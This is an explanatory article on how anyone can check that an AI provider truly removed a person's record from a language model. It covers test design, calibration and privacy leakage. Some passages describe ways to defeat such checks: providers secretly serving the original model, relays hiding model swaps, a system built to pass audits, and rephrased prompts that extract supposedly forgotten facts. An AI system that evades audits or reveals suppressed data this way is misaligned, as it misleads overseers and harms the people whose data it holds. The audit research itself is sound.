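| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 8, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

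OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, although it gave three months for GPT-4o. For some previews, it promises about two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google's lighter models can be available for less than 60 days in total. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash was available under its own name for eight weeks.

These periods apply to ordinary retirements, and a model replaced because of a deletion request might not get one. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, which could well include a legal duty to erase someone's data. A provider that took the request seriously would have good reason to withdraw the original model at once.

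A provider may also close a model to new users in the weeks before retiring it. Google Cloud blocks new access to a stable model one month before its retirement date. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them. Either rule would exclude Ana, who would be opening an account only to check on her record.

A tester also needs a version name to keep referring to the same model. Google moves names such as "gemini-flash-latest" from one model to another, as it did in January and May 2026. The redirected names in the table are more misleading because they look specific. A tester who saved answers from "gemini-2.5-pro" on November 30 and repeated the questions on December 2 would have been comparing two different models. Google had announced the change a month earlier, but the tester's software would have run without an error.

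Even when two versions are available side by side, comparing them may be a poor test of a deletion. Providers release dated versions to improve a model, and each new one usually differs from the last in many ways. For Ana to have a useful pair, the provider would have to release a version whose only change was the deletion.

### Copies that the customer controls

Anyone can download the parameters of some models, including the Llama and Qwen models that Gulati and Wunder tested. If a developer published both the original and the updated model, a tester could run any of the comparison tests, including those that need gradients. The tester could also take a digital fingerprint of each file to prevent disputes about which version produced which result.

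The check is easy when the parameters of both models can be downloaded, but deletion achieves least in those cases because a developer can't withdraw a public original. If the original was public before Ana made her request, copies are already on computers that the developer doesn't control, and releasing an updated model doesn't change them. If it was private, publishing it for the test would give a model that reflects her record to everyone who downloads it. A company that had trained on hospital records would have other reasons not to publish.

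A test of the published files would also leave open whether the provider's own API runs the same ones.

The other kind of copy is a customer's own fine-tuned model. This is the most realistic way for a customer to have both models. Suppose a hospital, rather than the company in the main example, chose the discharge summaries and used a provider's service to fine-tune a model on them. The hospital knows exactly which records it uploaded, so it can fine-tune a second model without Ana's summary and query both models for as long as the provider runs them. It also has plenty of retained records to use as controls.

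OpenAI is closing this route on its platform. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. They can keep using their existing models until OpenAI shuts down the base model. A hospital with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 would have to start training the replacement before January 6 and finish comparing the two models before GPT-4.1 shuts down on January 14. If its base model lasted longer, the hospital could keep using the model trained on Ana's record after January 6 but could no longer train one without it.

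The hospital has both models, but it ordered the retraining and supplied the files, so it is mainly checking its own work. Ana has to take the hospital's word for the result, as she had to take the company's word in the original example.

### What a removal request changes

A before-and-after test assumes that the provider changes the model. The large providers don't promise that.

As described earlier, OpenAI's removal service is meant to suppress information, and OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* likewise refers to removing verifiable personal data "from model outputs". OpenAI doesn't specify how it does this. It could filter the answers, train the model to avoid the subject, or do both. It decides each request separately, weighing factors such as the person's role in public life and the sensitivity of the information, and can refuse.

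Anthropic gives people who don't use Claude a right to request deletion of their personal data, subject to exceptions, but warns that acting on requests about its training dataset can be complex. It may reuse training material for newer models, so removing something from the dataset would affect those models. Its policy does not commit it to changing existing models. Anthropic also promises a reasonable effort on requests to correct false statements about a person, but says the complexity of language models may make correction impossible.

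According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people in some jurisdictions can object to the processing of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses. Users can also stop Google from using their future chats to improve its models. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

These channels are all forms, buttons or email addresses. None of the three companies offers an API operation through them that unlearns a record, and none promises to give the requester test scores or a report on the model. The company in Ana's example might agree to more in its contracts with hospitals, but Ana isn't a party to those.

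If a provider filtered Ana's details out of the model's answers without changing the model itself, a comparison of saved text would suggest a successful deletion. The log-probabilities from the model behind the filter would be the same as before, so comparing them would correctly show that the model hadn't changed. A user who sees only text can't tell filtering from deletion.

The request process does leave some people with saved answers. OpenAI asks for links to ChatGPT conversations that contain the information, and Anthropic suggests sending screenshots and the prompts that produced them. A requester who kept these could repeat the prompts later. The saved answers would be a poor sample, though, because people tend to keep only the conversations in which the problem appeared. A later answer might omit the information by chance. The original answer may also have come from a web search,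 which ChatGPT sometimes runs before it responds, rather than from the model's training.

Timing can also defeat this approach. For requests under European and British data protection law, Anthropic gives itself one month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex. A reply could therefore take longer than the 60 days' notice it gives before retiring a model, so the model in the screenshots might be gone before the requester hears back.

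### Other reasons for the answers to change

Even if Ana has saved good evidence from the original model and the provider has updated the model, she still has to connect the change to her request.

Providers often process deletion requests in batches. If Ana's summary was one of 1,000 in a batch, the update reflects all of them, and several hundred might come from the same ward and use the same template. If the provider deleted those but missed Ana's, the updated model would still assign much of her wording a lower probability than before. A test with suitable controls could detect the missed deletion, but the best controls would be retained summaries from the same ward, which only the provider or the hospital would have.

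A provider also changes its models for reasons unrelated to deletion, such as adding recent data, fixing faults or moving customers to newer base models. Gulati and Wunder found that even a small routine update changes the scores an audit relies on. Someone with API access usually can't tell how many such updates happened between two sets of queries, or whether any of them included the deletion.

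Answers can change even when the model stays the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several settings that an honest provider may change without documenting them, including the temperature, limits on which tokens can be chosen, repetition penalties and the standing instructions added to every conversation. Ana's drug combination might stop appearing because the provider had instructed the model to be more careful with medical details. This is probably the hardest confounder to deal with in text-only tests, because the user can't see the settings and, on many newer models, can no longer fix even the temperature.

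### Which model is answering?

The provider might instead lie about which model it serves. It could keep using the original model, which it has no reason to replace if nobody can tell, or it could send Ana's test questions to the updated model while still giving the hospitals the original. A relay, which is a company that resells access to other companies' models, might also secretly substitute cheaper models to save money.

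The label on a response offers no protection, because the sender also writes it. OpenAI's response format includes a "system_fingerprint" field meant to show when the configuration behind an answer has changed, but Anthropic always leaves it empty in its compatible interface. Even if filled in, the field would be weak evidence if the provider were under suspicion.

Several recent methods try to detect substitution from the model's answers. Model equality testing compares a sample of answers from an API with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. *API-TAIL* deals with a harder case, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model and returns just text. The legitimate changes listed above make substitution difficult to detect because they also make an API's answers differ from those of the trusted copy.

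If a provider lowers the temperature, all of its answers become a little more predictable. If it instead sends 5 of every 100 requests to another model, 95 answers look normal and the other 5 may look very unlikely for the model it claims to be serving. The test therefore adjusts for temperature and looks for extremely unusual answers. *API-TAIL* reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries, while keeping false alarms under control across a range of honest providers. The method also did better than adapted versions of two earlier kinds of test.

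This wouldn't help Ana much. To judge whether an answer is unlikely for the claimed model, a tester needs that model's probabilities, and only the provider has the updated model. Also, while a cheaper substitute differs from the advertised model on many kinds of questions, the original and updated models that Ana needs to tell apart may differ noticeably only on the forget set and similar records. If the provider kept serving the original, nearly all of its answers would look normal for the updated model too.

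Relays may also learn to hide a switch between models. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) finds that when one model takes over from another partway through a conversation, the second can take on traits that testers use to identify the first. Its ethics statement warns that relays could exploit this by switching later and leaving the first model's text in the conversation. A tester can avoid this particular method of hiding by starting a new conversation for every question.

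Some of these problems would disappear if a trustworthy party held both models and ran the tests directly. Even then, the results might not apply to the service that customers use. The GapVeil system described earlier passes a comparison of the two models while the original model still generates the answers.

### Keeping the original model for the test

Someone has to keep the original model, or a record of its responses, until the comparison is finished. If the provider keeps the model, it still has a version that reflects Ana's summary after telling her that the summary has been forgotten. Once the provider destroys the original, nobody can repeat the test or try a better one.

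A provider might reply that a model keeps no copies of its training text, as OpenAI says of its own models. That is a fair description of how models work, but it doesn't do much to answer the objection to keeping the original model. A comparison test can find a deletion only if the original responded to the record in a measurably different way, so clearer evidence that the deletion made a difference also strengthens the objection.

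Providers also keep old models for their own reasons. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, or parameters, of its models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. One reason is that researchers can no longer make comparisons once a model is retired. Its training data policy also allows it to keep personal data while it needs the data to investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behaviour. An archive of old models would make a later comparison possible, but it would also preserve whatever the models had learned from people who have since asked for their data to be deleted.

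As a compromise, the provider could withdraw the original model from ordinary service but keep it available for an announced 30-day period, only to return the log-probabilities of texts that people submit. Continued access to a retired model is plausible, since OpenAI already tells some developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

A retention window limits the delay but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the provider carries out deletions on the first of each month and keeps the previous model for another month. It deletes Ana's record on February 1 and destroys the last model trained on it on March 1. That day it also replaces the February model, which it must keep until April 1 for the next group of requesters. The provider never keeps a model trained on a deleted record for more than a month after the deletion, but it always has one model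 that it has told somebody it no longer uses.

The provider could also use escrow, depositing a copy of the original model with an independent organisation that runs the agreed test and then destroys the copy. Ana would no longer have to rely on the provider's calculations, but she would have to trust that the deposited model was the one the hospitals had been using. The provider could support this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file before anyone asked for a deletion. Escrow would also temporarily create another copy of the model she wanted rid of, and she would have to trust the organisation to keep it secure and destroy it on time.

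For a simple test, saving the model's responses and destroying the model seems better. Before the deletion, someone calculates the log-probability of each token in Ana's summary and in a set of controls. A 400-token summary produces 400 numbers. The provider can then delete the original model, and Ana can submit her own copy of the summary again when the updated model is ready. Whoever calculates the first results should sign and date them, because nobody will be able to check them against the original model later.

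This works for tests that use log-probabilities or a classifier's outputs. A tester could probably save activations for RUV in the same way, but TruVRF requires training copies of both models, so the tester needs the original itself. The controls are still a problem, because someone has to keep the text of other patients' summaries to repeat the measurements on the updated model. If one of those patients asks for deletion in the meantime, either the test loses that control or the provider delays that patient's request.

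## What does a measured difference prove?

With an honest provider and copies of both models, an auditor would avoid most of the practical problems above but would still have to interpret the result. In the earlier example, the log-probability gap was 2.0 for Ana's summary and 0.05 for a retained one. The auditor can conclude that the update changed the model's response to Ana's summary far more than its response to the retained one. But Ana wants to know whether the updated model behaves as if it had never trained on her summary.

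The gap alone isn't enough to answer that. If the provider also trains a reference model without her summary, the measured gap can be compared with the gap between the original and the reference. If that second gap is 2.1, the updated model is about where it should be. If it is 5.0, the update has gone less than halfway. If it is 0.6, the update has made her text much less probable than it would be under a model that never saw it, so her record stands out in a different way.

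Even a perfect match with the reference doesn't prove how the provider produced the model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) show that different datasets can produce the same model, so nobody can tell from the finished parameters which data went into them. They conclude that the only claim a provider can make that others can audit is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. This objection is serious if Ana wants proof of the procedure, but it matters less if she only wants the model to be free of her record's influence, because a model that matches the reference is free of that influence however the provider produced it.

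### Trying the test on a model that never saw the data

A deletion test should pass a model that was trained without the data. Gulati and Wunder checked whether a standard membership test does. They used two collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of research papers) and BookMIA (excerpts from books), and two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, chose 200 as the forget set, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the other 800. They did three runs for each combination of collection and model.

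Gulati and Wunder's membership score is the fine-tuned model's loss on a record divided by the base model's loss on it. Loss is the negative of the average log-probability, so a low score means that fine-tuning made the text easier to predict. They compared the forget set's scores with those of records not used in fine-tuning. The retrained model had trained on neither group, so its ROC-AUC should have been close to 0.5. They decided to trust a comparison group only if the average ROC-AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55.

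| Collection and comparison group | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, original comparison group | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, original comparison group | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, unused books from the same pool | Not tested | 0.523 |

A ROC-AUC of 0.122 means that in about 88% of pairs, the forget-set record had a higher familiarity score under the retrained model than the comparison record, even though the model had trained on neither. An auditor relying on this test would have accused a provider that had carried out the most thorough deletion possible.

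The likely cause is the choice of comparison books. BookMIA's labels separate books that were probably included in a base model's initial training from books that probably weren't. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the first group and the original comparison records from the second. Before fine-tuning, the models barely distinguished the two groups, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.46. Fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from the first group then probably helped the models predict other excerpts from that group, including the 200 left out.

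Qwen's result was much better with unused books from the first group, which supports this explanation. But Gulati and Wunder ran that check only after seeing the problem, and they didn't repeat it for Llama.

The same thing could easily happen with discharge summaries. If the auditor compared Ana's summary with summaries from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data, even a properly retrained model might predict hers more accurately, because it had learned her hospital's templates and abbreviations from other patients' summaries. The comparison summaries should come from her hospital, and the company must never have trained on them.

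### Measuring the change against retraining

Gulati and Wunder also used the retrained model to give the change a scale. Their *targeted shift fraction* for a group of records is:

targeted shift = [loss of updated model on the group − loss of original model on the group] ÷ [loss of retrained reference on the forget set − loss of original model on the forget set]

The score for the forget set is the average log-probability gap per token between the model before and after the update, divided by the gap that retraining would have produced. A score of 0 means that the update left the average loss on the forget set unchanged, and a score of 1 means that it raised the loss by as much as retraining would have.

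In an invented example, the loss on the forget set is 1.20 in the original model, 1.60 in the updated model and 2.00 in the reference. The updated model's loss has risen by 0.40, and the reference's loss is 0.80 above the original's, so the shift is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.5. If the loss on retained records rises from 1.20 to 1.24, their shift is 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 0.05. Both increases are divided by 0.80 so that the shifts can be compared.

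To find out how much shift can arise without any deletion, Gulati and Wunder measured it on the forget set for several other models:

| How they produced the model | Shift, ArxivMIA | Shift, BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the original fine-tuning with different randomness | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Trained the original model further on 200 new records | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.000 | 1.000 |
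| Retrained, then trained further on 200 new records | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Chance variation in training made almost no difference, but a routine update that deleted nothing produced 13% of the retraining shift on one collection and 6% on the other. A small positive gap on Ana's summary could therefore come from a routine update.

The last row shows that the same routine update made the forget set slightly easier for the retrained model to predict, perhaps because the new records resembled the old ones. An auditor would therefore need a reference that had gone through the same maintenance as the updated model. Otherwise, the comparison could be off by up to about a tenth of the shift. These figures are averages over 200 records, and the figure for a single record could well change more.

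#### What happened to the approximate methods

Gulati and Wunder required an updated model to meet four conditions:

- The membership test's ROC-AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55, with a comparison group that the retrained model has already passed.
- The forget set shifts by at least 0.5, and the retain set shifts by no more than 0.2 in either direction.
- Perplexity rises by no more than 10% on retained records and on a separate test set.
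- The training run finishes without numerical failure.

A method passed only if the models from all three runs met every condition. Gulati and Wunder set the limits by engineering judgement and fixed them before their confirmatory runs. The second condition sets no upper limit on the forget set's shift, so a model whose shift was three times that of retraining would meet it, and the membership test would have to detect the overshoot.

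On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining passed every time, but none of the approximate configurations did. Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained records; negative preference optimisation (NPO), a milder variant of gradient ascent; and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained records and diverge from them on the forget set. Gradient ascent had too little effect on the forget set when it was weak and damaged the model when it was strong.

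Some of the damaged models had excellent membership scores, including those from the four strengths of gradient ascent described earlier. The worst of these raised perplexity on retained records about 49-million-fold. A model this damaged predicts all text badly, so it no longer distinguishes deleted records from unseen ones. On BookMIA, with the better comparison books, a strong version of gradient ascent scored 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the retrained model's 0.523, but it exceeded the perplexity limit in all three runs and collapsed completely in two.

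*删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, describes how this kind of damage can look to a user. Researchers at Hefei University of Technology applied an existing unlearning method to a model that answers questions about images. When they asked which city a person lived in, the model repeated a single word over and over, and it gave the same word when they asked about the colour of someone's hair in a photograph. It had revealed no private information, so it would have scored very well on a test that counted only leaks.

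An average over several models can also mislead, because a provider deploys only one of them. At one mild strength of gradient ascent, the three ArxivMIA models met the shift and perplexity limits on average, but only one met both limits individually, and none passed the membership test.

These results cover two models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Gulati and Wunder also trained only a small set of added parameters and removed a fifth of the records. They don't claim that the three methods fail in general.

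### Searching for deletions and checking a known one

A positive result on one record means less when deletions are rare, as the earlier example of 100 deleted summaries among 10,000 others showed. Gulati and Wunder use the standard formula for *precision*, the share of flagged records that the provider really deleted:

precision = (share deleted × hit rate) ÷ (share deleted × hit rate + share not deleted × false-alarm rate)

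That example had one deleted record for every 100 others, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so precision is 0.95/1.95, or about 49%.

That problem affects someone searching a large pool for unknown deletions, but Ana already knows which record she asked the company to remove. For her, the relevant figure is the probability, before the test, that the company removed it. If she puts that at 50%, a positive result from the same test raises it to 99%. If she is more suspicious and starts at 10%, it rises to 91%.

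Both figures depend on the false-alarm rate being 1% for records like hers, which the auditor can check only with suitable controls. They also depend on the provider having removed the record either completely or not at all. An approximate method may remove it only partly, and a positive result would then show that the model changed, but not that it changed enough.

### Doing without a retrained reference

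If a provider can retrain the model for Ana's request, it can deploy the retrained model and doesn't need an approximate method. Gulati and Wunder therefore propose retraining in a few cases to establish that a test works, then using the test on deletions that take less compute. Other researchers have looked for different ways to use the retrained model as a reference, or for a calibrated substitute.

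A two-sample test checks whether the outputs of two models come from the same distribution. But two retrained models can differ from each other. As Ribero (2026) explains in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, training with a different batch size can change the distribution, so the test wrongly flags safely retrained models. Ribero and her colleagues instead compare three sets of outputs to see whether the updated model is closer to the retrained model or to the original.

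This test correctly passed the retrained models. Among simplified versions of several approximate methods, only the random-label method passed, while fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed. Being closer to the retrained model than to the original is still a modest requirement. Any targeted shift above 0.5 would qualify, so almost half of the retraining shift could be missing.

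*Forgetting-Rank*, a statistic from *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), accounts for training randomness by using several reference models. The tester trains these models without a given record, then ranks the updated model among them by its loss on that record. If the updated model is statistically no different from the references, it is equally likely to take any rank. With 19 references, it would have the lowest loss on Ana's summary only 5% of the time by chance, so that result would be a warning sign that the summary still influences the model. The published statistic averages the ranks over the forgotten records, but the same reasoning could apply to one person. The drawback is that the tester has to train 19 more models.

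Using a fixed pass mark avoids the compute needed to retrain a reference model, but *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports poor results from this. The retrained reference passed in only one of 45 experimental settings. A screen that ranked models relative to the base model did much better, accepting the reference in 44 settings and rejecting the model that still had the facts in all 45. It was weaker against models that only suppressed answers about particular people or things, catching 35 out of 45. Testing the screen also required retrained references, so it only saves retraining later.

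In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that needs neither a retrained baseline nor many shadow models. They tried it on ten unlearning methods and six datasets. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning passed. Methods that push the model away from good predictions on the forget set failed to remove that set's influence and made the model worse. Methods that use Fisher information or the Hessian, which describe how the loss changes around the current parameters, also failed, even those with a formal certificate.

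### A failure is easier to establish than a success

A formal certificate usually states a number, ε (epsilon), that limits how different the updated model can be from a reference trained without the data. In its simplest form, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[updated model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference is in S]

The same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε is 0, the two distributions are identical. When ε is 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one as under the other.

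Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate how large ε must be, using the following procedure:

1. They randomly choose about half of a pool of candidate records and add them to the training data.
2. They train a model and run the unlearning method on the chosen records.
3. Looking only at the updated model, they guess which candidates it had trained on and which it had never seen.

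After successful unlearning, their guesses should be little better than chance. If they are much better, ε must be large, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. The table shows the bounds for three methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and on text by Shakespeare. The photographs in the forget set were a random sample.

| Unlearning method | Lower bound on ε, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare |
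|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The Hessian-based method has a proven guarantee only for convex losses, which have a simple bowl shape, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. The bound of 142.5 shows how badly a certificate can fail when its conditions don't hold, and it agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding about this family of methods. The parameter covers the whole forget set, in this case images selected from 4,500 candidates, so the bound doesn't measure how much influence any single image still has.

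A low bound doesn't confirm a strong deletion claim, even though a high bound refutes one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tested a certified method called model clipping and found bounds of about 0. They got the same result when they weakened its guarantee to an ε of 100,000, which permits practically any difference. Perhaps the method works much better than its guarantee requires, or the audit can't detect what remains.

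This asymmetry helps with a disagreement about whether fine-tuning can make a model unlearn. Ye and colleagues found that methods based on it can work well, while Ribero and Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that it fails. They may have tested quite different versions. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues could still tell which images the model had trained on, which shouldn't be possible after a successful deletion. Passing another audit wouldn't overturn that result, so the evidence of failure is stronger for the version Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested.

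Their audit took 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each of these methods, and it judges the method rather than any particular deletion. A provider could publish such a result before Ana made her request, but she would still need a test of her own record. RULI, a set of tests from 2025, runs a likelihood test for each record, as Gulati and Wunder describe it. It separately measures how much the record still leaks and how closely the result resembles retraining, which an average can blur together. A forget set can look well forgotten on average while a few unusual records remain easy to detect, and the record of a patient with a rare combination of illnesses is more likely to be one of them.

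A model that passed an earlier unlearning test may fail a stronger one. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* introduces a stricter likelihood-ratio audit for language models and reports that the audit could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence.

### Asking for the same information differently

Even a test calibrated on a retrained reference covers only the responses it measures. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues show how much can depend on the wording of a question. Microsoft Research presented the study, by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

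Researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about TOFU's invented authors, then tried four unlearning methods on the facts about two of them. They first used Forget Quality, a standard measure that compares the updated model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model trained only on the retain set. Scores closer to 1 are better. Three of the methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and the fourth scored 0.765.

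Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model rewrite the 40 questions about the deleted authors in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority and unfinished passages to complete. If an attempt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed. By this measure, the attacks succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% without unlearning.

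The question format made a large difference. Multiple-choice questions succeeded in only 45% to 70% of tests. Ordinary questions translated into seven other languages revealed the answer 2.95% of the time, although Gupta and colleagues measured leakage differently for those.

The high success rates should be treated with some caution. A person checked ten of the responses and agreed with the judging model on seven. In two of the other three, the judging model had counted plausible but wrong answers as leaks.

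A larger problem is that Gupta and colleagues compare the attack results with those of the model before unlearning, whereas the relevant comparison for deletion is with a model that never trained on the two authors. In their printed example, the unlearned model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on him might well give the same answer, because it is easy to guess from his name. Running the attacks on a model retrained without the two authors would show how many of the successes came from guessing.

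Researchers at Anthropic avoid part of this problem by looking only at questions the models could answer before unlearning. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes tests of 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some models scored close to 25%, the expected score for random guessing with four options. The researchers then removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

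In several of the models, the researchers restored a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. A few dozen neurons could hardly contain all of that knowledge, so most of it had probably remained elsewhere in the model. This is stronger evidence than a successful prompt, but it requires full access to both models.

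An auditor should therefore compare more than one kind of response with the reference. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for including the models' internal representations and checking whether they changed as they would have under retraining. Zhou and colleagues' RUV, the activation test described earlier, doesn't quite do this. It uses retained records to rule out a general change in the model, but it has no target for how much the activations on the forget set should change.

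Even in theory, no single measure can show whether a model has unlearned a text. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that a text can affect scores based on the probability a model gives it, such as loss and perplexity, without anyone being able to extract it. They also prove that a text can be fully extractable while every such score looks normal. This second case requires someone to deliberately control how the model is trained or served, so it is much less of a concern when the provider is honest.

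### Deleting a record and erasing a fact

The tests by Gupta and colleagues and by Anthropic check whether a model can still produce certain information. Ana asked for one document to be deleted, and a test for the information can give a different result from a test for the document's deletion.

Suppose a patient's discharge summary states that she takes metoprolol, and so does a referral letter in the retain set. A model retrained without the summary may still answer correctly when asked about her medication. That model is the retrained reference, so it meets the standard for *record deletion* by definition. It would not have achieved *content erasure*, which requires the model to lose the fact wherever it came from. An auditor who gets the correct answer from the updated model has shown that the fact remains, but not that the provider failed to remove the summary.

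Content erasure needs a different reference model, trained without any document that contains the fact. Even that may not be enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out that facts presumed forgotten can persist through correlated information. Ana's heart condition, her other drugs and the notes from her last appointment might together make metoprolol the obvious guess. It may be impossible to list every document that helps a model make such a guess. General knowledge about cyberattacks is spread across a model's initial training data, so retraining without all the relevant text is hardly practical. In that case, direct tests of what the model can still do are probably the best evidence available.

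*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) offers some evidence that widely documented facts are harder to erase. After unlearning, a range of auditing techniques recovered a noticeable amount of the information on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, but made very little difference on TOFU. The paper suggests that this is because TOFU's authors are fictitious, so the unlearning method can work directly on the questions and answers from which the model learned about them. For a real person, nobody has a complete list of the texts the model learned from.

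That finding doesn't fit easily with Gupta and colleagues' high success rates on TOFU. Their attacks revised each failed question and counted partial answers, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different unlearning methods and scoring.

If Ana cares mainly about the fact, she should ask the company to find the referral letter and add it to the forget set. The auditor would then need a new reference model trained without either document, because the old one had learned about her medication from the letter.

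## What does access to both models reveal about other people?

A comparison test works because the difference between the two models contains information about the removed data. Anyone who can compare the models can look for that information, not just the person who asked for the removal. If the provider deletes Ana's summary and another patient's in the same update, the comparison Ana uses to check her own deletion also contains traces of the other patient's record.

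Databases have the same problem, as Hu and colleagues point out. Suppose a clinic never releases individual records but answers questions about totals. On Monday, it reports 500 patients, 37 of them with HIV, and a total of 1,240 hospital admissions. A patient named Ben then has his record removed, and on Tuesday the clinic reports 499 patients, 36 with HIV, and 1,229 admissions. Subtracting Tuesday's totals from Monday's shows that Ben has HIV and has been in hospital 11 times, which neither set of totals shows alone. If the clinic had removed two records before Tuesday's report, the subtraction would give only their combined figures.

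Comparing two models is less exact than comparing two totals, because the contributions of different records mix in the parameters and the randomness of training adds differences unrelated to the deletion. How much of Ben's record someone can recover depends on the type of model, the deletion method, and whether they can see the parameters or only the model's answers.

### Finding out whose record is gone

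*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of this leakage. The attacker has a record and wants to know whether a classifier's provider trained on it and later removed it. The attacker can query both models for the probability of each label and has other data for building practice models. In the main experiments, the provider deleted one record and retrained from scratch, so the deleted record had no influence on the updated model.

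The table compares the ROC-AUC of ordinary membership inference, which uses only the original model, with that of an attack using both.

| Model and data | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census records (Adult) | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet neural network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.496 | 0.511 |

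The decision tree was almost as accurate on new records as on its training records, so ordinary membership inference did no better than guessing. Publishing a second version after deletion revealed membership information that an attacker couldn't get from the first version alone. Decision trees are especially vulnerable because removing one record can change their branches. The digit classifier leaked almost nothing, so the risk varies widely between models. The attack was also weaker against SISA, probably because averaging the sub-models reduces the effect of one record.

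By comparing the two models, an attacker who had a copy of Ana's summary could learn that it had helped train the original model, which can reveal a diagnosis, and that somebody had wanted it removed. Retraining without the summary doesn't prevent this, because the difference between the models then contains all of the summary's influence.

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) formalizes the risk and distinguishes two kinds of attack. In deletion inference, the attacker tries to tell deleted records from others. In reconstruction, the attacker starts without the record and tries to recover its contents. Reconstruction is worse for Ana because it could reveal what her summary says to people who have never seen it.

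### Recovering what the record contained

Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary customers can often query both models. They tested whether a customer who sees only the models' output probabilities could infer the label of deleted images, which in a medical classifier might be a diagnosis. When a model loses training images from one class, its confidence in that class tends to fall, so the customer looks for the class with the largest drop.

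The researchers fine-tuned a classifier on 512 STL-10 photographs, about 50 per class, and removed some or all of one class. They repeated this for each of the ten classes. Guessing would identify the removed class one time in ten.

| Share of the class removed | Classes identified after retraining | Classes identified after an approximate update |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, or about 5 photographs | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
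| 50% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The approximate method leaked more because it changed the original model in a single step calculated from the removed photographs. Retraining adds random differences that partly hide the deletion. When only five photographs were removed and the model was fully retrained, the result was not much better than guessing. A single record in a large collection would probably be even harder to identify.

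The company that hosts the model can learn more because it has the parameters of both versions. When the provider had removed one photograph with the approximate method, Hu and colleagues could reconstruct it well enough to recognise the object. When the provider had retrained the model instead, they could do this only if the training set was extremely small, such as eight photographs. When the provider removed 128 photographs at once, some reconstructions still contained recognisable details, such as a cat's eye, but the researchers chose the five examples they show because they were readable.

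Retraining offers less protection for simple models. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied an attacker who has the parameters from before and after one deletion, and some public data from the same population, but none of the training data. For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, they show that

C × (original parameters − updated parameters) = a × deleted record

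a is a single number, and C is a matrix describing how the features vary together in the training data. After this correction, the parameter change is proportional to the deleted record. The attacker can estimate C from the public data. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, whereas ordinary membership inference on the original model alone had been close to guessing.

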